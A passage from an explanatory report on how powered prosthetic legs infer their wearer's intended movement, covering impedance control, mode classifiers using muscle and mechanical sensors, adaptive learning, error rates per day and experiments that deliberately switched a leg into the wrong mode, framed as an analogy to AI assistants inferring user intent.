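# Inferring what a user intends under shared control: powered prosthetic legs and AI assistants

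## How a powered leg and its wearer share control

A prosthetic leg replaces the part of a leg that a person lost to amputation or lacked from birth. After an above-knee (transfemoral) amputation, it must replace the knee, the ankle and the muscles that drove them. A powered prosthetic leg has a motor at one or both of those joints. The motors may act while the wearer is standing on the leg, so their controller needs to estimate what the wearer is about to do, such as walk on, climb, descend or sit down. Engineers call this intent recognition. A powered leg is an example of shared control, in which a person and a machine both determine the same action.

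AI assistants, which answer questions and carry out tasks on request, face a similar problem. A leg's controller works from joint angles, loads and sometimes muscle signals, while an assistant works from a few typed sentences that often fit several intentions. Both systems act on incomplete evidence of what the person wants, and a wrong guess affects that person directly, for example when a knee gives way under body weight or the assistant edits the wrong file. This report discusses legs first because the wearer's intention is usually plain to an onlooker, such as when they walk towards a staircase, and a wrong guess becomes obvious within a step.

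### What a motor adds

Frossard, Laux and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based recommendation of a powered knee for transfemoral bone-anchored prostheses*, sort prosthetic knees into purely mechanical ones without a microprocessor, passive ones with a microprocessor, and active ones. A passive microprocessor knee has sensors and a small computer that adjust how strongly the joint resists movement. The C-Leg, from the German company Ottobock, does this with hydraulic damping, and the Rheo Knee, from the Icelandic company Össur, with a magnetically controlled clutch. Neither can move the joint on its own. Össur's Power Knee, an active knee, has a motor and can add energy to a movement, as a muscle does.

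The difference is clearest on stairs. In *Configuring a Powered Knee and Ankle Prosthesis for Transfemoral Amputees*, Simon, Ingraham and colleagues (2014) fitted a motorised knee and ankle to six amputees, five with amputations above the knee and one through it. On their own prostheses, all six climbed stairs by bringing both feet onto each step, intact leg first. With the powered leg, they all climbed a four-step staircase placing one foot on each step, for the first time since losing the leg, while lightly touching the handrail. Two of the six had been going down ramps sideways, and they learned to walk down facing forwards, letting the powered knee bend slowly under them. When they walked up ramps, the motorised ankle pushed off at the end of each step.

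Standing up from a chair is hard with a passive knee because the joint can generate neither torque (turning force) nor power, as Wu, Haque and Shen (2017) point out in *Obtaining Natural Sit-to-Stand Motion with a Biomimetic Controller for Powered Knee Prostheses*. *The clinical effects of the Össur Power Knee* (Best, Seelhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared the current Power Knee with the passive knees that seven above-knee amputees already wore. The three less mobile participants stood up about 29% faster with the factory controller and 37% faster with an experimental one, but they did not complete more repetitions. The four fitter participants completed about two fewer repetitions per 30-second round with the factory controller.

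A motor therefore doesn't guarantee a better leg. *Toward personalizing prosthesis prescription* (Herrin, Kestur and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised crossover trial in which ten above-knee amputees took home each of three knees for about a week. In a two-minute walking test, they were 12% faster on the C-Leg and 9% faster on the Rheo than on the Power Knee. Six of the ten already wore some version of the C-Leg, so familiarity may explain part of its lead, but it can't explain the Rheo's, since nobody's own knee was a Rheo. However, two of the three less mobile people in the study by Best and colleagues later got a Power Knee of their own. One response to such mixed results is the design in *A new approach to a powered knee prosthesis* (Culver, Vailati and colleagues, 2023), which behaves as a passive knee in most activities and adds power only in those that need it.

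### One stride

A stride runs from one heel strike to the next by the same foot. Stance is the part from heel strike to toe-off, when the foot is on the ground, and swing is the rest.

Simon and colleagues divided the stride into four phases. On level ground, the heel lands with the knee nearly straight. During early and mid-stance, the knee stays firm while the ankle lowers the sole to the floor and lets the shin roll forward over the foot. In late stance, as weight passes to the other foot, the knee loosens and the ankle drives the toes down, pushing the body forward. In swing flexion, the foot is off the floor and the knee bends so that the toe clears the ground. In swing extension, the knee straightens in time for the next heel strike.

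The controller moves from one phase to the next when readings from the leg's own mechanical sensors cross set thresholds. It is a finite-state machine, meaning that it steps through a fixed list of states and has separate settings for each. The number of states is largely the designer's choice; *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* (Zhang, Liu and Huang, 2015) used five.

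### Three layers of control

The gait phase alone does not determine how the joints should behave, because in early stance the knee must behave differently on a stair than on a pavement. Most research legs handle this with a control hierarchy. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) sets out its general form, and *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the convention.

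The high level picks the locomotion mode, a type of movement with its own settings, such as level walking or stair ascent. The middle level works out the current gait phase and looks up how each joint should behave in that mode and phase. The low level compares each joint's actual behavior with this target and drives the motors to reduce the difference.

At the high level, either an algorithm or the wearer can choose the mode. The research leg in *Effects of a Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis on Intact Joint Biomechanics* has a mode classifier, an algorithm that picks the mode from sensor data. It uses limb movement and an ultrasonic distance sensor above the ankle to choose among sitting and standing, walking, stair ascent and stair descent. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* (Fleming, Stafford and colleagues, 2021) notes that on commercial legs, sensors trigger changes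 of gait phase, but the wearer often has to signal a change of mode deliberately, for example with a particular body movement. The Power Knee's factory controller relies on such cues, and some participants in the study by Best and colleagues found them difficult to master.

### The same knee angle in three modes

The middle level usually specifies a joint's behaviour through impedance control, which makes the joint act like a spring and damper. The rule is

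torque = −K × (angle − rest angle) − B × (angular velocity)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, the rest angle is where that spring would settle, and B is the damping, which resists movement in proportion to its speed. Changing the mode or the phase changes these three numbers. The leg that Simon and colleagues used had two joints, four phases and five modes, so it had 120 of these numbers, plus 20 thresholds for moving between phases.

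In this example, the foot has landed and the knee is in early stance, bent at 50 degrees and momentarily still, so the damping term is zero. A straight knee is at zero degrees and bending is positive, so a negative torque straightens the knee. The step is invented, but the settings below come from the ranges that Simon and colleagues published.

| Mode | K (Nm per degree) | Rest angle | Torque at 50° | Torque at 55° |
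|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level walking | 3 | 50°, the angle at landing | 0 Nm | −15 Nm |
| Stair ascent, weight partly on the leg | 3 | 27.5° | −67.5 Nm | −82.5 Nm |
| Stair descent | 1 | 90% of the current angle | −5 Nm | −5.5 Nm |

In walking mode, the knee applies no torque at 50 degrees and pushes back only if it starts to buckle. In stair ascent, the rest angle moves from about 50 degrees towards 5 as weight comes onto the leg. Halfway through that change, the motor is already pushing with three quarters of its 90 Nm maximum, which lifts the body. In descent, the rest angle stays just behind the actual angle, so the spring hardly resists and damping provides most of the support. With the damping coefficient B at 0.2, a knee bending at 100 degrees per second meets a further 20 Nm of resistance. A wearer expecting to be lifted would get almost no help from the walking settings, and with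 the descent settings the knee would slowly fold.

In *Controlling Powered Prosthesis Joint Impedance Over Continuous Stance Transitions*, Cortino, Cheng and Gregg (2026) stress that the rest angle need not match the angle the joint is meant to reach. The motor supplies a torque, the wearer's weight and hip supply others, and the knee settles at the angle where they balance. Controlling the angle directly would make the leg rigid against the ground, so Cortino and colleagues use impedance control in stance. They keep position control for swing, when the foot is in the air and accurate placement matters more.

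### Who decides what

The wearer chooses the path, moves the hip and with it the rest of the leg, and decides when to shift weight onto and off the leg. The controller determines how the knee and ankle respond. Tucker and colleagues call roughly this division "shared control", in which the user gives the high-level command and the device carries it out. They argue that it spares the user mental effort.

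In practice the division is less clear, partly by design. Simon and colleagues tied several settings to the load on the leg, so that the faster a user shifted weight onto it on a stair, the faster the knee straightened. No one had to change the settings when the user changed pace. Wearers also influence the leg in ways its designers did not plan. An intact knee bends slightly just after heel strike, and a powered knee can do the same, but when Simon and colleagues configured it that way in preliminary tests, users fought the motion to keep the knee straight. Azocar, Mooney and colleagues (2020), in *Design and clinical implementation of an open-source bionic leg*, saw the same behavior in three above-knee amputees and attributed it to habit. On a passive leg, pulling back with the hip at heel contact locks the knee and prevents a fall. On a powered leg, this action is an override, a user's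 action that replaces or cancels the machine's decision, and users can do it without a button. The researchers chose not to train the three participants out of the habit because they would be going home on passive legs that required it.

The leg also influences how its wearer walks. A motor that swings the shin forward helps determine step length. One of the less mobile participants in the study by Best and colleagues felt that the Power Knee forced him to take longer steps, which he thought could be a nuisance in a crowd.

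### Steady steps and transitions

Most steps are much like the one before. Xu and Wang (2021), in *Noninvasive Human-Prosthesis Interfaces for Locomotion Intent Recognition*, call a mode steady when it lasts a whole gait cycle, and call a cycle with more than one mode a transition. They count ten common transitions: from level walking to standing, ramp ascent, ramp descent, stair ascent and stair descent, and back from each. Cortino and colleagues define the transition stride more exactly. It begins when the prosthetic foot lands with both feet on the old terrain, and ends when that foot next lands, on the new terrain. When someone starts up a staircase, it covers the prosthetic leg's last stance on the floor and its swing up onto the stairs.

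If the prosthetic leg leads onto a step, it has to swing differently than in ordinary walking, or the toe will catch. If it trails, its stance has to differ. People with passive legs often avoid the problem by always leading with the same leg or by pausing before the step. A powered leg could let them walk onto the step without doing either, but only if its controller switches to the right mode in time. Joint and load sensors detect movement only after it has begun. Electromyography (EMG), which records electrical activity in muscles, provides a signal some tens of milliseconds earlier, because a muscle's electrical activity precedes its force.

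A controller may pick the right mode too late. Tucker and colleagues use the term critical time for the latest moment at which the controller can decide and still have the leg switch modes properly. To test how much this timing matters, Zhang and colleagues had five able-bodied people, wearing a powered knee on an adaptor, and two above-knee amputees walk on and off an 8-degree ramp. The experimenters switched the knee to the correct mode at one of ten moments spread over two gait cycles. Everyone completed every transition without stopping, though some timings left people unsteady. Each type of transition had a window of about three to four gait phases in which the switch disturbed nobody, so the timing is somewhat flexible, at least on ramps. Stairs differ more from level walking, and Tucker and colleagues warn that excessive delay there may make the wearer lose balance.

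Picking the wrong mode is a separate failure, and deciding early does not prevent it. Its effect depends on how much the two modes differ. Simon and colleagues used the same settings for level walking and ramp ascent, so confusing those two on their leg would have changed nothing, whereas the table above shows what confusing stair ascent with stair descent would do. Shim and colleagues point out that when a mode classifier makes an error, the leg gives the wrong assistance for a whole stride. They say people with lower-limb amputations take 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, so a classifier with 99% accuracy would still make 30 to 40 errors a day. This calculation is crude because it treats every step as a new decision with the same chance of error. Azocar and colleagues give a higher figure of about 6,000 steps a day, which would mean about 60 errors.

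## Predicting the next step: the Chicago powered knee and ankle

The 99% in that calculation is hypothetical. Much of the evidence on what real classifiers achieve comes from a group at Northwestern University and the Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago, which worked with a motorised knee and ankle designed by engineers at Vanderbilt University. The table of knee torques above uses settings from Simon and colleagues, who belong to this group. The group wanted a leg that changes mode without the user pressing a button or making a special movement. In Northwestern University's *Building a Better Prosthetic Leg for Amputees* (2015), group member Levi Hargrove said that bionic limbs will be useful only if they are safe and intuitive to control.

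### Reading muscles one phase at a time

Muscle signals give a head start of 30 to 100 milliseconds, but they are hard to interpret during walking. A thigh muscle switches on and off within every stride, so the same reading can mean different things at heel strike and in mid-swing.

In 2009, Huang, Kuiken and Lipschutz dealt with this by classifying each phase of the stride separately. They could treat the signal as roughly steady within a short window next to a gait event, such as heel strike or toe-off. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2017) reports that this early method was around 90% accurate for seven modes in two above-knee amputees. An error on one step in ten would be intolerable in a leg that acted on the classifications, but these participants wore passive legs, which couldn't. The 2009 study still showed that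 what remains of the thigh muscles carries information about where the wearer is going.

Mechanical sensors carry different information from EMG, and combining the two is known as sensor fusion. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* (Hu, Rouse and Hargrove, 2018) cites an early test with five above-knee amputees on a passive leg, in which EMG and load readings together gave fewer errors than either did alone. However, the controllers of commercial legs have used only mechanical sensors, according to the systematic review *Electromyography-Based Control of Lower Limb Prostheses*.

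### From signal to decision

*An Adaptive Pattern Recognition Algorithm for a Powered Lower Limb Prosthesis*, Spanias's 2016 doctoral dissertation from the Chicago group, describes each stage. Steel electrodes inside the socket, the cup that holds the residual limb, pick up signals from nine thigh and hip muscles 1,000 times a second. Thirteen mechanical sensors on the leg take readings 500 times a second, measuring joint angles and speeds, motor currents, and the leg's load, acceleration and rotation.

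At heel contact or toe-off, the controller takes the last 300 milliseconds of every signal, which is 300 readings per muscle and 150 per mechanical sensor, or 4,650 in all. It then reduces each signal to six summary numbers, called features, for a total of 132. For a mechanical sensor, these are the mean, standard deviation, maximum, minimum, first value and last value. For a muscle, they are the average size of the signal, the total length of its trace, how often it crosses zero, how often it changes direction, and two coefficients that describe how each EMG reading depends on those just before it.

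The classifier turns those numbers into a mode, and the leg keeps that mode, right or wrong, at least until the next gait event at which it can switch. (Some newer designs avoid this by having no modes to choose between: in *Continuous volitional control of a bionic leg supports diverse walking patterns*, from 2026, three below-knee amputees controlled the joint continuously with their muscles.)

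### The linear discriminant rule

The Chicago group mostly used linear discriminant analysis, an old and computationally cheap method. During training, an experimenter switches the leg by remote control while the participant walks, so every recorded step comes with its correct mode. From these steps the computer works out the average feature vector of each mode, μ, and one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features scatter around those averages and vary together. For a new step with features x, each mode gets a score:

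score = μᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ + ln(prior probability of the mode)

The classifier picks the mode with the highest score. Because all modes share the same Σ, each score is linear in x and the boundary between any two modes is flat.

In this example with invented numbers, a leg at toe-off selects level walking or stair ascent from two features, the average thigh angle and the average size of one muscle's signal. In both modes, the thigh angle has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the muscle signal has one of 10 units. The two vary independently, so each feature adds a separate term to a mode's score: (mode average × reading) ÷ variance, minus (mode average)² ÷ (2 × variance). The new step has a thigh angle of 14 degrees and a muscle signal of 34 units.

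| | Level walking | Stair ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Average thigh angle in training | 10° | 20° |
| Average muscle signal in training | 20 | 40 |
| Score from the thigh angle | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Score from the muscle signal | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Total, with equal priors | 8.4 | 8.8 |

The stair-ascent entry for the thigh, for instance, is 20 × 14 ÷ 25 − 400 ÷ 50 = 3.2. Based on the thigh angle alone, the leg would stay in walking mode. Adding the muscle signal puts stair ascent ahead by only 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%.

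Information from earlier in the stride enters through the prior. The group used a dynamic Bayesian network, here a chain of such classifiers in which each passes its result to the next. One version had eight links, at the start of stance and swing and at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each. The probabilities from one link, suitably transformed, become the priors of the next. Suppose the earlier links gave level walking a prior of 80% and stair ascent 20%. Adding the logarithms of these priors changes the totals to 8.18 for walking and 7.19 for stairs, and the leg stays in walking mode, which now has a probability of 73%. If the earlier evidence had instead favoured stairs by 60 to 40, stair ascent would be the more likely mode, at 69%. Stride history therefore protects against a single odd reading, but it can also keep the leg in the old mode when the wearer has switched to a new activity.

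### The trial published in 2015

Between August 2012 and November 2013, the group compared two controllers on a powered leg that acted on the controllers' predictions in real time. One used the 13 mechanical sensors alone, and the other also used stride history and EMG from nine muscles. Seven amputees took part, six with above-knee amputations and one with a through-knee amputation, and all of them walked at home and in their community on passive legs. They completed a circuit of level ground, ramps and stairs with each controller, in random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which one was running.

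| Controller | Mean steps per person | Steps misclassified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical sensors alone | 692 | 14.1% | 9.3% to 18.9% |
| With EMG and stride history | 683 | 7.9% | 6.1% to 9.7% |

The error rate fell from about one step in seven to one in thirteen, a difference of 6.2 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 9.7, P = 0.01). This is strong evidence of an improvement, though its size is uncertain. The intervals for the two error rates overlap slightly, but this matters less because each person was compared with themselves.

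The cause of the drop is also uncertain, because the better controller had two additions and the trial didn't test them separately. Spanias later attributes the whole drop to EMG, which the trial's design can't support.

A laboratory circuit also leaves out much of what matters to someone taking the leg home. The participants used the same ramp and stairs repeatedly, so little of the terrain was unexpected, and transitions were far more frequent than in an ordinary day. The trial counted wrong predictions, not falls, and an error that nobody felt counted as much as one that threw the wearer off balance. Most EMG studies of this kind took place within a single day, before the electrodes had much chance to shift. The group later noted that its earlier systems had needed participants to walk rather deliberately, repeating each task in the same way, and that such a system might be less reliable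 outside the laboratory.

Even so, the trial was a harder test than the more common offline analysis, in which researchers run a classifier on recorded steps. Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, give an error of 2.9% offline and 7.9% in real time for the trial's EMG method. They list two other systems with similar gaps, from 2% to 5% and from 1.2% to 3.7%. One reason is that recorded steps don't change when the classifier makes a mistake. When a real leg enters the wrong mode, the wearer's gait changes, the next readings look less like the training data, and another error becomes more likely. Many of the improvements below have only offline results.

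### Fewer modes to choose from

Someone walking down a ramp isn't about to climb stairs on the next step. The group therefore gave each mode its own classifiers, which could choose only between staying in that mode and plausible transitions out of it. At heel contact in ramp descent, the options were ramp descent and level walking. At heel contact in level walking, they were level walking, ramp descent and stair descent. A full version had eight classifiers, including one at mid-stance and one at mid-swing for staircases with an odd number of steps, where the change to level ground comes at a different point in the stride.

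Spanias cites error rates of 2% on steady steps and 20% on transitions for a system that used stride history, and 2.1% and 8.0% for one that also used mode-specific classifiers. These figures come from separate studies, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference. As one would expect, the improvement was on transitions, where the error rate had been much higher.

But the leg's current mode now limits which mode it can enter next. If it has wrongly entered ramp descent and the wearer reaches a staircase going up, it can't switch directly to stair ascent and must first return to level walking. Each classifier also needs its own training examples, and some transitions are rare. The group had no toe-off examples of going from stairs or ramps back to level ground, so it used one shared classifier there.

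Merging modes shortens the list further. Earlier classifiers had often confused level walking with ramp ascent, and the two modes had nearly identical settings, so the group combined them into a single class. This removes a large number of errors, many of them harmless. The drawback is that the leg can't give the wearer special help on an uphill slope. These studies didn't measure how much merging alone contributed. A system without EMG that combined merging with mode-specific classifiers, extra sensors and a step that condensed the features had an offline error of about 1%, compared with 4.2% in an earlier study that also used mechanical sensors and stride history.

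### Waiting 90 milliseconds

Soon after the heel lands on a slope or a lower stair, the load and angle readings begin to differ from those on level ground. A classifier that decides at the instant of contact cannot use these differences, so the group moved the 300-millisecond window to end 90 milliseconds after each gait event and delayed the leg's response to match.

Six amputees, five above the knee and one through the knee, walked on the leg while an experimenter made every switch correctly but 90 milliseconds late. They climbed three-step and four-step staircases, approached them at various angles and speeds, and sometimes stopped on a stair. Several said they liked not having to pace out their steps before the first stair. Afterwards the researchers ran both kinds of classifier on the recordings, using only the mechanical sensor data, and sorted the errors by the effect each would probably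 have had on the wearer.

| Offline result | No delay | 90 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at heel contact | 1.65% | 0.43% |
| Error rate at toe-off | 0.47% | 0.13% |
| Error rate on transitions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Errors in 21,355 decisions, all six people | 212 | 66 |
| Of these, likely to upset balance badly | 33 | 12 |

The largest improvement was at heel contact in ramp descent, where the error rate fell from 6.8% to 0.86%. The overall error rate and the rate of serious errors both fell by about two-thirds.

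The delay keeps the leg on its old settings for the first 90 milliseconds after each such event, sometimes with the wearer's weight already on it. That is about 4.6% of these participants' average stride of nearly two seconds. They noticed the delay at toe-off, for example when starting up the stairs from standing, but not at heel contact, and it didn't stop them from using the leg. A longer delay might reduce errors further, as long as it stayed within the critical time for switching. Because the experimenter made all the switches, the study shows that people tolerate a correct switch that comes late, but it doesn't show how they would cope with the errors that remain.

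### Does the leg still need muscle signals?

These changes weakened the case for EMG. Spanias compared classifiers with and without it on recordings from six above-knee amputees, first in a simulation of the older control system and then in the new one, with its extra sensors, mode-specific classifiers and delay. Adding EMG lowered the error in the old system by 0.44 percentage points on steady steps and 1.55 on transitions, but raised it in the new system by 0.01 and 0.10 points. The control system had a clear effect on error in the statistical test, and EMG had no significant effect.

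A study of six people could have missed a small benefit, and Spanias suspects that the EMG recordings were not of the best quality. But electrodes in a socket are a nuisance, and a better load sensor or a short wait is much easier to live with. The 2015 result suggests that the mechanical-only controller of the time lacked useful information, but it doesn't show that the information has to come from muscles.

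The added information might, for example, come from the other leg. Hu and colleagues put sensors on both legs of ten able-bodied people and found in an offline analysis that adding just one sensor on the opposite side significantly reduced errors. They also report preliminary data from one above-knee amputee on a powered leg. The wearer would have to put a sensor on the intact leg every morning, but that is less of a burden than putting on nine electrodes.

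### Signals that drift

Another problem with EMG is that the signal changes over time. Electrodes land in slightly different places each time the wearer puts the socket on, and they may lose contact with the skin during the day. Sweat and fatigue change the signal too. Liu and colleagues add that people new to a powered leg gradually change how they walk on it. A classifier with fixed averages becomes less accurate as the wearer's signals move away from those averages.

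Spanias first gave the leg a way to detect unfamiliar muscle (EMG) signals. The controller calculates how probable the new EMG features would be if they came from the same distribution as the training data. If the logarithm of that probability is more than three standard deviations from its training average, the controller ignores EMG for that decision and relies on the mechanical sensors. He tested this on recordings from eight amputees, in which he corrupted one of the nine channels with the kind of hum a loose electrode produces. The check caught every fault, and the controller made 93% fewer errors on steady steps and 70% fewer on transitions than a classifier that used the corrupted signal.

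This makes the leg safer but loses whatever benefit EMG would have provided. When four of the amputees came back for a second session, the check accepted their muscle signals on only about 30% of steps. To use the rest, the classifier would have to learn how the signals had changed.

### How a classifier learns its own mistakes

Learning requires labelled examples, and outside the laboratory no experimenter is present to label them. The obvious substitute is the classifier's own prediction. If it predicted stair ascent, the controller labels that step as stair ascent and updates the averages.

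Liu and colleagues tried a cautious form of this, keeping only the steps on which the classifier was confident, which they defined as an entropy below 0.6. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each mode. It is zero when one mode has all the probability and about 1.61 when five modes are equally likely. A 90–10 split between two modes gives 0.33, so the step is kept, but a 60–40 split gives 0.67, which is too high. In offline tests with two able-bodied people and one above-knee amputee, the method maintained or restored performance when the signals changed gradually. In a real-time test with another amputee, it was more reliable across sessions than a fixed classifier.

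Gradual change is easier to handle, because most confident labels are still correct while the averages adjust. An abrupt change can produce labels that are confident and wrong. In the invented example above, suppose an electrode shifts overnight and now reads 45 units instead of about 20 during ordinary walking, with the thigh at 12 degrees. Walking scores 9.8 and stair ascent 11.6, so the classifier picks stair ascent with a probability of 86%. The entropy is 0.41, which is low enough for the step to pass the filter with the wrong label.

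If the stair-ascent average came from 20 training steps, adding 20 of these mislabelled walking steps moves it from 20 degrees and 40 units to 16 degrees and 42.5 units, closer to the wearer's ordinary walking. With the covariance unchanged, the classifier then gives the next such step a probability of about 95% of being stair ascent. That is higher than before, so the confidence filter is even less likely to reject the mistaken label.

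Spanias's remedy was to take the label from other evidence. After the stride, a second classifier identifies the type of step from mechanical sensor data covering the whole stride, usually about a second and a half. Spanias calls this backwards estimation, and observes that it is easier to tell what someone did than what they wanted to do. The method doesn't use EMG, so a shifted electrode can't corrupt the label directly, and it uses much more than 300 milliseconds of signal. The controller then attaches the label to the features it stored before the step.

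The two can differ, because a leg in the wrong mode changes the step that follows. He therefore also trained the second classifier on deliberate errors, such as walking down a ramp with the leg in level-walking mode, so that it would still label the step as ramp descent. This works only for the kinds of errors included in the training data.

Six above-knee amputees tested the complete system in real time, most of them several weeks after the training session. Backwards estimation mislabelled 1.69% of steps, while the classifier that controlled the leg was wrong on 3.97%. As the averages adapted to the wearers' muscle signals, the share of predictions that used EMG rose from 69% in the first quarter of the session to 97% in the last. The error rate stayed about the same, so EMG no longer improved accuracy in this control system. No one walked with a non-adaptive version for comparison, so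 the steady error rate can't be attributed to adaptation. The full set of tasks took 23 of the 30 milliseconds available in each cycle, which left little computing time to spare.

Adaptation may be more useful for new wearers, because collecting a full set of training steps is tiring and takes a long time, and classifiers trained on other people make more errors. In a preliminary study, two able-bodied people walked on the leg using an adapter, each starting with a classifier trained only on the other. The classifiers, this time adapting to the mechanical sensors, made 49 errors for one person and 25 for the other. Fixed classifiers would have made 67 and 41 on the same steps. When Spanias tested the classifiers on each person's earlier recordings, adaptation reduced the error on transitions from 22.9% to 10.2% but did not improve it on steady steps. One or two examples of a transition were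 often enough.

These new wearers still faced frequent errors at the start, when they had the least experience with the leg. An experimenter also had to trigger updates to the classifier's weights by hand, because recalculating them during walking made the leg malfunction.

### Bone-anchored legs in 2025

Some amputees have too little thigh left to hold a socket well. Surgeons can instead fix an implant in the bone to hold the prosthetic leg, which is called osseointegration. Without a socket, nothing rubs against the electrodes, but a short residual limb may have less muscle to record from. Ahkami and colleagues tested real-time prediction in five above-knee amputees with such implants. They recorded the activity of eight muscles, the movement of the thigh, shin and foot, and the force under the heel. Like the Chicago group, they used linear discriminant analysis with separate classifiers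 for each mode and gait event.

The mean error was 5.7% offline and 11.6% in real time, and individual averages ranged from 1.2% to 23%. Ahkami and colleagues counted errors only in the few gait events around each transition, where classifiers do worst, whereas the Chicago trial counted every step. The higher real-time error therefore does not show that the field has gone backwards since the Chicago trial's 7.9% in 2015. The spread between people is more informative than the mean, which is not useful when a method is nearly perfect for one wearer and wrong almost a quarter of the time for another. Five participants are too few to establish what made the difference.

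Many correct predictions also came late. On average, the classifier recognised the start of stair ascent about 1.1 seconds after the leg should have switched, and the start of stair descent about 0.8 seconds after. It recognised the change from stair descent back to walking 0.3 seconds early. Some of the delay may be an artefact, since an experimenter marked the transitions by hand, and errors fell when the researchers allowed a wider window around each mark. Some of it was built into the classifier, which could decide only twice per stride and so, after missing a transition, could not decide again for up to half a stride.

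Adding EMG helped more here than in the later Chicago work. Offline, the error was 25% with muscle signals alone, 8% with motion sensors alone and 5% with both. These participants wore their own passive legs, which lacked the sensors built into the Chicago prototype, so EMG had more missing information to supply. The passive legs also had no motors for the classifier to control. Its predictions went to a screen that only the experimenter could see, so a wrong one could not trip anyone or disturb the next step. With a powered leg, the real-time error might be higher because a wrong prediction could disturb the next step, or lower if wearers learned from how the leg responded.

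### Errors per day

The table uses Shim and colleagues' estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day to compare these results in terms that matter to a wearer. It assumes that the laboratory error rates would hold all day.

| Source of the error rate | Steps in error | Errors per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 trial, mechanical sensors alone | 14.1% | 423 to 564 |
| 2015 trial, with EMG and stride history | 7.9% | 237 to 316 |
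| Adaptive system tested by Spanias | 3.97% | 119 to 159 |
| Hypothetical classifier with 99% accuracy | 1% | 30 to 40 |
| Hypothetical classifier with 99.97% accuracy | 0.03% | about 1 |

Outside the laboratory, though, most steps in a day involve no change of mode. Suppose that 100 of 3,500 steps are transitions, and that the leg has the mode-specific error rates given earlier, 2.1% on steady steps and 8.0% on transitions. It would get 92 transitions right and 8 wrong, and it would switch modes when the wearer didn't intend it to on about 71 of the other 3,400 steps. More than four in ten of the leg's mode changes would then be false alarms, even though its accuracy on steady steps is nearly 98%. Lowering the error rate on steady steps would do more for this wearer than perfecting the transitions. Hu and colleagues consider transition errors especially destabilising, but describe errors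 on steady steps as harder to anticipate and more frustrating.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a leg errs on fewer than one step in 4,000, a tester would need about 12,000 steps without an error, even if the steps were independent. The seven participants in the 2015 trial took a total of about 4,800 steps with the better controller.

Many errors would do little harm. In the 90-millisecond study, 12 of 21,355 delayed decisions were errors likely to upset balance badly. At two decisions per step, that is three to five such errors a day. However, the researchers used their judgement to classify the errors, based on an earlier experiment with a different leg, and nobody had walked on this leg while it made those errors.

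## Switching a leg into the wrong mode on purpose

The most direct way to learn how a wrong mode affects a wearer is to switch the leg into one while somebody walks on it. In 2012, Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and He Huang, then at the University of Rhode Island, did this with a motorised knee their group had built. Instead of a mode classifier, they used a program that sent the leg a wrong mode at a chosen point in the stride for a chosen length of time.

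The pilot study had one participant, an able-bodied man who wore the knee on an adaptor and had already practised with it for 30 hours. He walked on a treadmill at his own pace, with a harness and parallel bars to protect him from falls. The leg started each trial in walking mode. Every few strides, the program switched it to the settings for standing, walking up a ramp or walking down a ramp, then switched it back after 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds.

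The controller divided stance into three phases. In stance flexion the knee bends slightly as it takes the body's weight, in stance extension it straightens, and in pre-swing the weight shifts to the other foot. These three phases and two swing phases, combined with three false modes and three durations, gave 45 kinds of error. Each trial repeated one kind at least ten times, and the man reported whether he felt stable or unstable. The table shows the shortest error that felt unstable for each phase and false mode.

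| Phase of the error | False mode: standing | False mode: ramp ascent | False mode: ramp descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance flexion | 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Stance extension | none | 300 ms | none |
| Pre-swing | 200 ms | none | none |
| Swing flexion | 200 ms | none | none |
| Swing extension | none | none | none |

He felt unstable during 11 of the 45 errors. Five of these lasted 200 milliseconds and six lasted 300, while none of the 15 errors that lasted 100 milliseconds made him feel unstable. Any false mode made him feel unstable during stance flexion if it lasted long enough, but none did during swing extension.

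Very short errors are harmless, which helps some control systems more than others. A classifier that revises its decision many times a second can correct an error before the wearer notices. The Chicago leg could switch modes only at certain gait events, so a wrong decision at heel contact could last for most of stance, far longer than any error in the pilot.

### A knee that gives way and a knee that stays straight

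When the program switched the leg to ramp ascent during stance flexion, the knee bent too far under the man's weight and began to buckle. The spring rule from the first section suggests how this can happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the walking settings have a stiffness of 3 Nm per degree and a rest angle of 10 degrees. With the knee bent at 15 degrees and momentarily still, the motor pushes it towards straight with 15 Nm. If the wrong mode moves the rest angle to 25 degrees, the motor instead bends the knee with 30 Nm, adding to the bending caused by the man's weight. A spring that was merely too soft would also let the knee sink. Switching back after 200 milliseconds restores the correct settings, but by then the knee is more bent and the body lower than the man expected.

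Standing settings caused the opposite problem in swing flexion. The motor did too little work to bend the knee enough, and the leg swung forward too straight. Standing settings in pre-swing could also disrupt the knee's bend before it had properly begun. In stance flexion, they made the knee bend too little and too late, so it cushioned the landing poorly. Zhang, Liu and Huang thought this might push the body's centre of mass up suddenly.

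By contrast, using ramp-descent settings for 300 milliseconds during swing extension changed the knee's path little from that of an ordinary stride. In general, the knee's movement changed visibly during errors that felt unstable but hardly at all during those that felt stable.

### Mechanical work change

To put a size on each error, the researchers calculated how far it changed the mechanical work done at the knee. Work is torque times angular velocity, summed over time:

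work = ∫ torque × angular velocity dt

The motor's work is positive when the motor drives the movement and negative when it resists. A motor that applies 10 Nm while the knee turns through 20 degrees, or 0.35 radians, does 3.5 joules of work. If the wrong mode's settings reduce the torque to 4 Nm over the same movement, the motor does 1.4 joules, so the work change is −2.1 joules.

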